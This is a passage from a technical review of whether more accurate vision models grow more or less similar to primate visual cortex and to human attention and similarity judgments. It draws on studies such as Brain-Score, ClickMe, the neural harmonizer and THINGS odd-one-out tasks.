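The weakest point is the small number of photographs. The face-patch recordings provide 4,046 image patches per brain area for one monkey and 1,134 for the other, but patches from one photograph share the same objects, lighting and background. The number of independent tests is therefore closer to 14 per monkey than to the number of patches. Testing 135 models does not solve this problem, because they all predicted responses to the same pictures. If those 14 pictures happened to suit older networks, the newer ones would all do worse. ImageNet also has no category for faces, although many of its photographs contain them.

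The Brain-Score recordings reduce some of these doubts because they cover many more images, include neurons that respond to many kinds of objects, and show the same trade-off. But their images look unlike ordinary photographs. A simple classifier could distinguish them from ImageNet pictures with 98.7% accuracy, compared with only 56.5% for the face-patch photographs, which is little better than guessing. The decline on Brain-Score could therefore come partly from modern networks performing poorly on unfamiliar images, but this would not explain the decline on the face-patch recordings.

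The noise ceiling in the face-patch study is also unusual. The monkeys did not see the same picture repeatedly in the same position, so the researchers could not compare responses to repeats. They instead set each neuron's ceiling at its highest correlation with any other recorded neuron. This could make every score too high or too low, but the ceiling is the same for all models, so it is unlikely to create a decline.

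Networks that Linsley and colleagues trained to rely on the same image regions as people predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the other models did, so those other models had not reached the limit of how well these recordings can be predicted.

The two comparisons between individual models are less informative than they look. If EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 predict IT equally well, the curve may have risen and fallen between them, or it may have been flat. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about which recordings it used for this comparison, citing the standard Brain-Score data in the text and the face-patch data in the figure caption. If the caption is right, the comparison depends on the same 28 photographs.

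Another result in the 2025 paper suggests that scale itself does not cause the decline. Linsley and colleagues split the library's models by accuracy at TResNet and checked which properties predicted neural scores in each group. Among the less accurate models, higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data went with better scores. Among the more accurate ones, no design choice made a detectable difference, including parameter count, number of layers and variety of training data. If size were making models less brain-like, parameter count should have mattered in this group.

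The Brain-Score trend line could peak at 70% accuracy partly because people who wanted to predict the brain worked with networks of about that accuracy. The line follows the best-scoring models at each accuracy, and the model at the peak, VOneGRCNN-52e-full, came from a workshop paper about improving neural predictivity. Most of the more accurate models came from engineers who wanted accuracy and had no reason to improve brain scores. This explanation does not apply to the library of ordinary vision models, where the trend reversed at TResNet.

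#### A decline in the information that separates categories

A different method gives firmer evidence of the decline. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared 43 ImageNet models with recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images, 400 from each of eight categories, so this study avoids the problem of very few images.

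The method uses only the information that separates one category from another. For a pair such as boats and chairs, it finds the direction in a model's representation along which the two categories differ most clearly. An image's position along that direction measures how boat-like or chair-like its representation is. The same calculation on the monkey's neural responses gives each image a second position. The method then correlates the two sets of positions within each category, so a high score means that the boats with the most chair-like representations in the model also have the most chair-like representations in the monkey's brain.

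The models' average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, compared with 0.57 between the two monkeys. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation of −0.70). Training on larger datasets did not improve the similarity.

Qian and colleagues used the layer just before each model's output, whereas Brain-Score searches for the best-matching layer. An accurate classifier's final layers are the most specialised for its own categories, so an earlier layer might match the brain better. The result is therefore good evidence that the late stages of accurate models differ more from V4 and IT, but weaker evidence about the models as a whole.

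### The case for a plateau

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways, including design, training data and training method. Gokce and Schrimpf reduced this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They used standard designs ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, varied the width and depth of some, and trained them on anything from one image per category to a full dataset. They then measured how well each network predicted activity in macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT, and how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates.

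The table extends their two fitted curves from 10^19 to 10^22 operations of training compute. C is again in units of 10^13 operations, so it rises from 10^6 to 10^9:

| Training compute | Behaviour: 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06) | Brain: 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 operations | 1 − 1.4 × 0.437 = 0.39 | 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.110 = 0.42 |
| 10^22 operations | 1 − 1.4 × 0.288 = 0.60 | 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.036 = 0.46 |

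A thousandfold increase in compute adds 0.21 to the behavioural score but only 0.04 to the brain score. At 10^19 operations, the brain score is already nearly 90% of its limit of 0.48. The behavioural score has no limit below 1, but reaching 0.9 would take about 10^32 operations, ten trillion times as many. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that their formulas may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

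The limit of 0.48 measures something different from the 48.5% that Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014. Gokce and Schrimpf's score is based on correlations, each divided by its ceiling, and covers four brain areas, while the 2014 figure is explained variance in IT alone. The similarity between the numbers therefore does not mean that ten years of work brought no progress.

The plateau does not seem to depend on the training method, since it appeared with both self-supervised training and training on labels. Networks that began with very different scores, such as convolutional networks and vision transformers, reached similar scores once they had enough data. Gokce and Schrimpf also tested 94 ready-made models, including CLIP and DINOv2, which had learned from far larger image collections. These matched primate behaviour better, but their brain scores levelled off too.

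#### What more data added

Adding data raised the estimated limit on alignment slightly more than adding parameters did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that the overall alignment score would level off at 0.44 as they enlarged the networks while using all the training images. When they increased the number of images instead, the estimated limit was 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million images whose categories reflect objects that matter in people's daily lives.

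The kind of image mattered as well. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the curve for ImageNet and EcoSet, and training on handwritten digits had almost no effect. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared two network designs trained on different datasets and found that ImageNet, with roughly one million pictures, gave the best predictions of neural activity. Training on much larger sets of 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram images gave worse predictions. These datasets also differ in what the network had to learn from each image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of images.

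Extra compute raised scores more for later brain areas than for earlier ones. The gain was smallest for V1, increased through V2, V4 and IT, and was largest for behaviour. An average over the four areas can therefore look flat even if the IT score is rising or falling slightly. The individual IT scores are more informative about the inverted U than the combined curve is. Gokce and Schrimpf found that these scores still correlated positively with accuracy across all their networks, as did the scores for every other area.

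### The case for a continued rise

Studies of the human brain have generally found that larger or more accurate models predict its activity better. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, that differed in size, length of training and type of training image. They compared the models with two kinds of brain recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and the fMRI data came from eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 scenes. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second, and the MEG data came from four people who had viewed 22,500 images.

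Four sizes of the model learned from the same 1.7 billion images. Every increase in size improved the predictions of brain activity:

| DINOv3 version | Parameters | Average correlation | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 | |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 | 0.005 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 | 0.004 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 | 0.002 |

The correlations are low because they average over many voxels, including some far from the visual areas, and because Raugel and colleagues did not divide them by a noise ceiling. The best voxel reached 0.45 with the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

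Each row has roughly four times as many parameters as the one above it, yet the gains shrink, as they would if the score were approaching a plateau. It is unclear whether the rise continues at 7 billion parameters. Raugel and colleagues describe the largest models as the most brain-like, but they report an average correlation of 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter model, below that of the Small version. This would be a fall at the largest size if the figures were comparable, but they may not be, because that model had a longer training run and they analysed it separately.

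Scores also rose with training, fastest at the beginning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 before training and reached half of its final score in about the first 2% of training. Kumar and colleagues found that the Perceptual Scores of ImageNet classifiers peaked early and then dropped, but this model's score did not follow that pattern. To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the Large version on 10 million images each. The copy trained on ordinary photographs predicted brain activity better than the copies trained on satellite pictures or microscope images of cells, even in V1.

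Part of the gain from size could come from the fitting procedure, because larger models have longer representations, which give the linear mapping more numbers to work with. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review of language models, describes an experiment that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After the researchers corrected for the length of the representations, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A similar check on DINOv3 would be worthwhile, since the difference between Small and Giant is only 0.011.

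#### A comparison of 594 vision models

A much larger study, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also found a rise. It compared 594 vision models, with between 1.3 million and about 1 billion parameters, against the same collection of human fMRI recordings. It used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether images that produce similar activations in a model also produce similar responses in a brain area. This method does not fit a mapping between the two, so a longer representation does not get extra weights to fit to the data.

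ImageNet accuracy correlated with brain alignment at 0.53. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 28% of the variance in alignment between models, and many accurate models were less brain-like than less accurate ones. At the same accuracy, transformers aligned slightly better with the brain than convolutional networks. The gains shrank as accuracy rose, but Shen and colleagues report that alignment kept increasing among models close to the maximum ImageNet score, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in alignment above 70% accuracy.

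More recent human fMRI studies suggest the same. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision models with higher ImageNet accuracy were closer both to the human visual cortex and to one another. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), V-JEPA 2, a recent family of self-supervised video models, scored highest, but some models matched the brain about equally well, so the ranking barely distinguished them.

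### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Recordings | Models | Horizontal axis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | Macaque IT: Brain-Score data and 28 photographs in face patches | 104 and 135 ready-made models | ImageNet accuracy | Decline |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Macaque IT | Brain-Score entries and hundreds of library models | ImageNet accuracy | Rise, then decline |
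| Qian and colleagues | Macaque V4 and IT, 3,200 images | 43 ready-made models | ImageNet accuracy | Decline |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT | Over 600 trained for the study, 94 ready-made | Compute, data, parameters and accuracy | Plateau |
| Raugel and colleagues | Human fMRI and MEG | Eight versions of DINOv3 | Parameters and length of training | Slowing rise |
| Shen and colleagues | Human fMRI | 594 ready-made models | ImageNet accuracy | Slowing rise |

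The choice of horizontal axis alone does not explain the disagreement, because studies that all used ImageNet accuracy found different trends: a decline in macaques, a plateau in macaques and a rise in people.

Species and recording method are more promising explanations, since every decline comes from macaques and every continued rise from people. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) tested this on a small scale by comparing five versions of one small network, four trained with different learning rules and one untrained, with human fMRI and macaque recordings. The results were similar across the two kinds of data for early visual areas, but the networks ranked differently in higher areas. The difference could come from the species or from the recording method. An fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so a model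 might match the combined signal well without matching what individual neurons do.

Scanners also cover areas that the macaque studies left out. In Raugel and colleagues' data, larger models mainly improved predictions in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, far beyond the ventral stream. In V1 and V2, only the smallest models gained significantly from being larger. Their result is closer to Gokce and Schrimpf's than the headline findings suggest. Both groups found that scale helps little in early areas and more in later ones, and that each further increase helps less.

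Species cannot explain why the macaque studies differ, because Gokce and Schrimpf, Qian and colleagues, and the Brain-Score comparisons all use recordings from the same experiment, with the same kinds of objects and backgrounds. Some studies find a plateau and others a decline, probably in part because researchers chose different models and drew the trend differently. Linsley and colleagues follow the best models at each level of accuracy, while Gokce and Schrimpf fit a formula that cannot turn downward. Larger recordings would help to decide between a plateau and a decline. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* scored 162 models using the responses of two macaques to 22,248 photographs of objects. Plotting such scores against accuracy would be a far better test than one based on 28 photographs.

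The scoring method is the most likely reason Qian and colleagues found such a clear decline. A fitted mapping can use any information in a layer, whether or not the network relies on it to recognise objects, but their method counts only the information that separates categories. A highly accurate network could still contain most of the information needed to predict IT, which would keep its neural predictivity steady, while relying on different features than the monkey does to tell a boat from a chair.

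## Which parts of an image models and people rely on

A person and a model can both recognise a monkey in a photograph, but the person may use its face while the model uses the trees behind it. Researchers look for such differences by comparing the model's attribution map, which marks the regions that most affect its decision, with a map of the regions that people consider important. Linsley and colleagues get their third inverted-U curve from this comparison and the first two from brain activity.

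### How ClickMe maps what matters to people

Most of the human maps come from ClickMe, an online game. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. A player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it and paints over the parts that are most useful for recognising the object. After the first click, the brush follows the cursor until the round ends, which discourages players from marking scattered dots. A neural network classifies the image from the painted parts alone. The round ends when the right category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Players earn more points for faster recognition.

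The game drew 1,235 players, who made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 per image. Averaging the maps of an image shows how likely players were to paint each part of it. They mostly painted animals' faces and vehicle parts such as wheels and cockpits.

Maps from ClickMe correlated strongly with those from Clicktionary, an earlier game that used a second person instead of a network. This suggests that ClickMe players didn't simply learn to paint whatever helps a network, which would have made their maps less human.

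Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the painted regions are enough for recognition. They briefly showed 120 people partly hidden images and gave them about half a second to say whether each contained an animal. One group saw the regions that ClickMe players had favoured and reached its best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible. The other group saw regions that attract attention when people look at a picture without a task, and needed the whole image to reach its best accuracy.

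This result shows that people can recognize objects from the painted regions alone, but not that they normally ignore the rest of the image. ClickMe players also knew the category and were looking for the object, so their maps may understate how much people use the background.

### From a model's gradients to a score

To make an attribution map, Fel and colleagues calculated how sensitive a model's decision is to each pixel. If f(x) is the score that the model gives to a category for image x, the importance of pixel u is the gradient

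g_u = ∂f(x) / ∂x_u

This is how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. One backward calculation through the network gives the value for every pixel. Fel and colleagues chose this method because it is fast, works the same way in every network, and has no settings to adjust.

For each image, they ranked the pixels by importance in the model's map and in the human map, then correlated the two rankings. They averaged the correlations over images and divided by the human ceiling of 0.66.

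### The rise, the peak and the fall

Among the 84 networks in the 2022 study, agreement with people peaked at 38%, reached by DenseNet-121, and fell as accuracy rose further. Even these low scores may overstate how closely the networks match people. Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map, which is strongest in the centre because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be there. They used this map to predict the individual human maps. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better, so half of them matched people no more closely than a map that is the same for every image.

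In 2025, Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, smoothing the gradients to reduce visual noise in the maps. Agreement rose with accuracy, peaked at an adversarially trained network, and then dropped sharply. This network was probably a Wide ResNet-50, which has more features per layer than a ResNet-50. The wide version is named in both figure captions and a later sentence, although the paper's first mention of the network is "ResNet-50".

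The height of this peak is also unclear. The paper says the network captured about 50% of the variance in human maps, which would normally mean a correlation of about 0.71. But the researchers measured agreement with correlations, so the 50% may instead be a correlation of about 0.5 after adjusting for the human ceiling.

The two studies found the peak at different networks, although Fel and colleagues also tested adversarially trained ones. The turning point therefore seems to depend on the choice of models or how the researchers calculated gradients. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so the 2025 turning point is probably below human accuracy, even though the paper describes the gap as growing once models pass human accuracy.

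Linsley and colleagues found that training data and training method helped explain agreement among less accurate models, but not among more accurate ones. They suggest that accurate models increasingly use background textures, overall image statistics and even text labels in the picture. Their examples include a vision transformer that relied on watermarks and backgrounds.

Models' internal features also provide evidence that they can detect such context. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) broke down the representations of a standard vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP into separate features, and found features for backgrounds in all three. The examples include a feature for watermarks. However, the presence of a feature does not show how much a model's decisions depend on it, or whether more accurate models depend on it more.

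### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then tried to remove the trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty during training when a network's attribution map differs from the human map. Training minimises the loss

L = λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j²

The first term is the new one:

- g is the network's attribution map and φ is the human map.
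- P_i shrinks both maps to several sizes, indexed by i, so the network does not have to match imprecise brush strokes pixel by pixel.
- z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only the pattern matters.
- The plus sign replaces negative values with 0, which limits the comparison to regions of above-average importance.
- λ₁ sets how much agreement with people counts.

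The other two terms are standard. L_class penalises wrong labels, and the last term penalises large weights θ. About 200,000 of the 1.2 million ImageNet training images have human maps, and the first term applies only to those.

The harmonizer raised a vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6%. The raw correlation, before dividing by the human ceiling, rose from about 0.19 to 0.48. The transformer's ImageNet accuracy also improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved on both measures, while EfficientNet-B0 came to agree much more with people but gained little accuracy.

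These networks were trained to produce human-like gradient maps, so a high score on such maps is less informative than results on tests they were not trained for. In a study of rapid recognition, described below, harmonized networks used visible parts of objects more like people did. In the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, the networks that best predicted the face-patch recordings from IT were also harmonized, and they explained 50–60% of the variance. An ordinary ResNet-50 relied heavily on backgrounds and edges to predict these responses, whereas a harmonized one relied on faces, arms and heads.

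The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, since the same network design can become both more accurate and more human-like, but the networks that avoided it needed human data. The 2018 ClickMe study had already found that the details of these data matter. Linsley and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with an added attention module, which learns to weight parts of the image, and used the human maps to guide it. This cut its error rate from 53.9% to 49.3% on a test set of ClickMe images. Guiding the module with boxes around the objects worked less well, so the benefit came from more than information about the object's location.

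Later work applied the same idea to other human data. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained a vision transformer with maps of where people look. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) used eye tracking to train a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to understand first-person video. Of the ten image patches the model attended to most, the share that fell where people looked rose from 42% to 68%. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize CLIP because training it costs so much, and they warn that a model of that size might need more human maps.

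Changing a network's training objective can also raise agreement, without using human maps in training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* compared eleven versions of one network with the same design, size and training data. Their objectives ranged from pure classification (α = 0) to pure modelling of what images look like (α = 1). Agreement with ClickMe was highest at α = 0.3. The maps were diffuse and fragmented at α = 0, focused on the object at 0.3, and lost that focus as α rose further. This inverted U has the training objective on its horizontal axis, rather than capability or scale. Differences in objective could therefore explain some of the differences between models in the 2022 and 2025 curves. The study does not establish whether mixed training would remove the trade-off in the most accurate models.

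### Do gradient maps show what a model uses?

The main objection to the ClickMe curve is that plain gradients are a poor guide to what a model uses. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested attribution methods by ranking an image's pixels by supposed importance, then either removing them from the image in that order or adding them to a blank one. If the ranking reflects what the model uses, the model's confidence should fall quickly as pixels are removed and rise quickly as they are added. On a ResNet-50, plain gradients scored 0.18, the lowest of the attribution methods compared. The highest score was 0.41, for RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. Plain gradients still did much better than randomly placed blobs, which scored about zero.

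Part of the problem comes from the design of many convolutional networks, which shrink their grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. This leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients, even in an untrained network. Filtering out fine detail raised the score of plain gradients from 0.18 to 0.28, but the best amount of filtering differed between networks, and filtering helped transformers less. A comparison based on unfiltered gradients may therefore partly measure how clean each network's gradients are.

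But fine-grained noise alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off after shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which removes most fine detail. They also found it with Clicktionary's maps of 200 other images. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched for small pixel changes that would make each of 283 networks change its answer. The more accurate the network, the less these changes matched the regions that ClickMe players had painted (correlation −0.53). But this search also follows gradients, so the result is not fully independent.

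#### A test without attribution maps

The best independent evidence is the rapid-recognition experiment, which directly compares the decisions of people and networks. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people greyscale images that revealed between 1% and 100% of the object pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important. Participants had 550 milliseconds to see each image and say whether it contained an animal. The researchers gave the networks the same images and compared how quickly accuracy improved as more of the object appeared.

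More accurate networks again tended to be less human-like, so the decline does not depend entirely on gradient maps. BagNet33, which recognises objects from small patches, matched people most closely. It is much less accurate than DenseNet-121, so the peak comes at a lower accuracy on this test. The images came from only ten categories of animals and vehicles. Although both tests show the same overall trend, they differ on which networks are most human-like, and the networks' scores on this test had no significant correlation with their scores on Clicktionary's maps (0.21).

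#### Transformers and attention

Researchers can also make a map from a vision transformer's attention weights, which show how much information each patch receives from the others. Attention rollout combines these weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final representation. When Fel and colleagues used this method, the harmonizer's large benefit disappeared. The ordinary vision transformer's maps had a correlation of 0.393 with human maps, and the harmonized transformer's had 0.38.

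This result also makes the ordinary transformer look more human-like. If 0.393 is a raw correlation, it is about 60% of the human ceiling. If it is already adjusted for the ceiling, it is 39%. Both are well above the same network's gradient score of 28.7% and at least as high as DenseNet-121's 38%, the highest gradient score of any ordinary network in the study. The comparison with DenseNet-121 is not a fair one, because attention rollout requires attention layers and DenseNet-121 has none. But the transformer's low position on the curve does depend on the attribution method.

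Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer changes how a transformer uses information in its decisions rather than where it attends. The rapid-recognition results support this, since the harmonized transformer's decisions became more human-like. Gradients are arguably closer than attention to what ClickMe is meant to measure, because a network can gather information from a region without that information affecting its answer.

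Two 2026 studies show how much the choice of comparison matters. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared eye-tracking data with attribution maps, which show the parts of an image a model relies on. It tested three network designs on bird photographs, chest X-rays and faces showing emotions, using attribution methods suited to each design. Convolutional networks had diffuse maps that correlated well with human gaze in general settings, while transformers often focused on small details. Vision Mamba, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence, did well on medical images. On natural images, its maps covered almost exactly the same area as human gaze but had almost no correlation with it, because they emphasized different places within that area.

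*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared human gaze with the attention maps of two large vision-language models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, and four models trained for the study. A map that favours the centre of every image also predicted gaze well. The four trained models predicted gaze beyond what this map could, but their advantage was smaller than their raw scores suggested. Molmo's attention maps looked the most like maps of edges.

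Neither study measured how agreement changes as models become more accurate, so neither confirms or refutes the inverted U. Thomas Serre of Brown University co-authored all the studies described here that report a decline in agreement with ClickMe. A comparison by another group, using masking methods such as RISE and a range of current foundation models, would be a stronger test than adding more networks to the existing gradient curve.

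## Judging which objects are alike

A lizard can resemble a leaf in colour and texture, but people group it with dogs and horses. Attribution maps cannot show whether a model does the same, because each map covers only one image.

Most of the evidence on this comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. People look at three of the photographs and pick the one least like the other two. A model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of these choices that it matches. Larger and more accurate vision models score barely higher on this measure than smaller ones, but training data and training method affect the score a great deal.

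### How a model picks the odd one out

Asking people to pick the odd one out of three objects avoids rating scales, such as 1 to 10, which people use differently. The third object also gives the other two a context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which belong together as food when the third object is a table. When the third object is wine, the milk is more similar to the wine than to the tomato.

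A model never receives the question. Researchers run the three photographs through it and compare the representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers:

s_ij = (x_i · x_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

Here x_i and x_j are the representations of images i and j. Three images form three pairs, and the image outside the pair with the highest similarity is the model's odd one out.

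Suppose a network gives tomato and milk a similarity of 0.62, milk and table 0.38, and tomato and table 0.31. Tomato and milk are the closest pair, so the network picks table as the odd one out. If wine replaces table, with a similarity of 0.70 to milk and 0.40 to tomato, then milk and wine become the closest pair and the network picks tomato instead, even though the similarity between tomato and milk is still 0.62.

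Researchers also calculate the score after fitting a linear probe, as they did for the EfficientNet and ResNet odd-one-out figures given earlier. The probe is a matrix that reweights and mixes the numbers in each representation so that the closest pair in each triplet matches people's choices as often as possible. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted it on some objects and tested it on triplets made up entirely of other objects. Probing narrowed the differences between networks with different training objectives, which shows that flexible fitting can make it harder to tell which model is most human-like.

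Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the similarities between all pairs of images in a set, which means 6,903 pairs for 118 images. The researcher lists how similar people find the two images in each pair and how similar they are in the model, then correlates the two lists, usually by rank. The human list can come from a multi-arrangement task, in which people move pictures around a screen so that similar ones end up close together. Unlike neural predictivity, basic RSA fits no mapping, so it tests the similarities a model already has.

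### Training mattered, size did not

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested networks ranging from AlexNet to a giant vision transformer that Google trained on its private JFT-3B collection. Across all networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was 0.099, and it rose to 0.222 after probing. Parameter count had no visible relationship with odd-one-out accuracy. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) on two sets of human arrangements also showed no benefit from size or architecture.

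The researchers built a second triplet task from the broad categories of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images, so that category labels instead of human opinion determined the right answer. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance on that task, so the weak correlation on the first task does not mean that triplets are a poor test of networks in general.

Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives got clearly different odd-one-out scores, while different architectures trained with the same objective got similar ones. Among self-supervised networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to give altered copies of the same photograph similar representations and different photographs dissimilar ones. They matched people better than three methods that train only for similarity between copies, although those three had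 higher ImageNet accuracy. Differences in training probably also explain the gap between the two ResNet-152 networks discussed earlier.

Training data also affected the scores. After probing, the models trained on captioned images and the JFT transformer scored between 60% and 61.5%, higher than the networks trained on ImageNet. That is about 80% of the way from guessing to the human ceiling of 67.22%. The models trained on captioned images scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data would close the remaining gap.

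Training on more natural categories did not help either. Networks trained on EcoSet, which is based on objects from daily life, did worse on object similarity than those trained on ImageNet.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of object. Networks represented food and animals well but did poorly on objects related to sport or royalty, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. Image-text models led on almost every concept after probing, but without it they were among the worst on vehicles.

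### What a flat line rules out

If human alignment rose steadily with capability, the most accurate networks would have the highest odd-one-out scores. Under an inverted U, they would score below moderately accurate networks. Scores that stay flat as accuracy increases fit neither pattern.

However, a correlation near zero can also come from scores that rise and then fall. For example, five networks with ImageNet accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% and odd-one-out scores of 40, 50, 55, 50 and 40% would have a correlation of exactly zero, even though their scores form a symmetric inverted U. The correlation of 0.099 is therefore strong evidence against a steady rise but weak evidence against a peak.

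Comparing architectures gives the better evidence against a peak. With the objective held fixed, networks that differed widely in ImageNet accuracy had similar odd-one-out scores, with no sign of a turning point. The image-text models and the JFT transformer, among the most capable vision models of their time, also scored highest after probing, whereas an inverted U would place models like these past the peak, where scores fall.

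Two results complicate this. First, AlexNet and the EfficientNets had the lowest scores on most concepts after probing. Because AlexNet is much less accurate than the EfficientNets, scores among the ImageNet networks alone could rise and then fall as accuracy increases, although differences in training could produce the same pattern. Second, image-text models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower odd-one-out scores before probing. After probing, the relationship became slightly positive, so the more accurate models still contained the relevant information but gave it less weight.

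Alignment must also rise somewhere, since a network that has learned nothing useful can only perform at chance. Jigsaw and RotNet, two early self-supervised methods with poor ImageNet accuracy, matched human judgments substantially worse than later self-supervised methods did. The flat line describes networks that are already competent, so it is closer to a plateau.

### A learning task in which larger models did better

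Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, found a rise using the same photographs. In one experiment, 91 people delivered 120 pictured objects, each to one of two dinosaurs, and had to work out the hidden rule for which gifts each dinosaur liked, such as one wanting metal objects. In the other, 82 people chose one picture from each pair to collect rewards that depended on a similar hidden property.

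No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalise. To imitate this, the researchers gave a simple linear model a network's representations of the pictures a person had already seen, along with the correct answers. They checked how well the model's prediction for the next picture matched that person's choice.

The study tested 86 networks, including some language models. Among the vision models, those with more parameters tended to predict people's responses better (rank correlation 0.48), as did those trained on more images (0.52). CLIP models took the top seven places in the first experiment and the top six in the second.

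CLIP's success makes the effect of size harder to interpret, because CLIP models also had the largest training sets. Demircan and colleagues compared networks of the same size trained on the same 15 million captioned images. Networks trained to match images with captions predicted people's behavior better than those trained with SimCLR, which doesn't use captions, and networks trained with both methods predicted it best. Part of the apparent benefit of scale may therefore come from captions. The task may also matter, since a model with many usable features can do well at learning a rule even if those features barely affect its overall similarities.

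Demircan and colleagues also found that networks that did well on the learning tasks tended to do well on the odd-one-out task (correlation 0.54 before probing, 0.61 after) but badly on ClickMe (−0.43). Fel and colleagues' harmonized networks predicted choices in the learning tasks worse than ordinary versions did. A model can therefore become more human-like in which parts of an image it relies on and less so in how it generalises about objects.

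### Object concepts in language models

If captions help vision models group objects as people do, a model trained only on text might also do well. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested this by using object-concept representations from LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model with 70 billion parameters, to predict people's choices about the THINGS photographs. The predictions stayed below the study's human ceiling of 67.67%.

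In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues instead collected 4.7 million answers from language models asked to choose the odd one out. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images.

Du and colleagues used each model's answers to give every object a list of 66 numbers, one for each dimension, chosen so that similarities between the lists reproduced the answers. Many of the dimensions had a clear meaning, such as being related to animals or having a fine-grained pattern. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used an equivalent analysis of 4.7 million human answers to study brain scans. That analysis also has 66 dimensions, including "red",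 "round" and "animal-related". The models' dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

Some of this clarity may come from the method, which allows no negative numbers and favours lists that are mostly zeros. These constraints tend to produce dimensions people can interpret. The result shows that language models group objects in broadly human ways, but not whether larger models do so better. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's, but these models differ from text-only ones in many ways besides being able to process images.

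*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* provides a cleaner comparison because it used two sets of image networks with the same architecture, training images and random starting weights. One set learned to name categories, and the other learned from a large language model's representations. The second set agreed better with human judgements of how similar scenes are. Training on category labels penalizes every wrong answer equally, so a network can learn to tell a lizard from a lime without learning that a lizard is more like a dog than like a lime.

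### AligNet: training models on human-like similarities

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to teach vision models these missing relationships. Training directly on THINGS does not work well. By then the dataset had 4.7 million human answers from 12,340 people, but they covered only one photograph of each object. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that powerful models quickly overfit to so few images and forget earlier skills. AligNet, the method developed by Muttenthaler and Greff's team, uses the human answers to train one model, which then produces training data for others.

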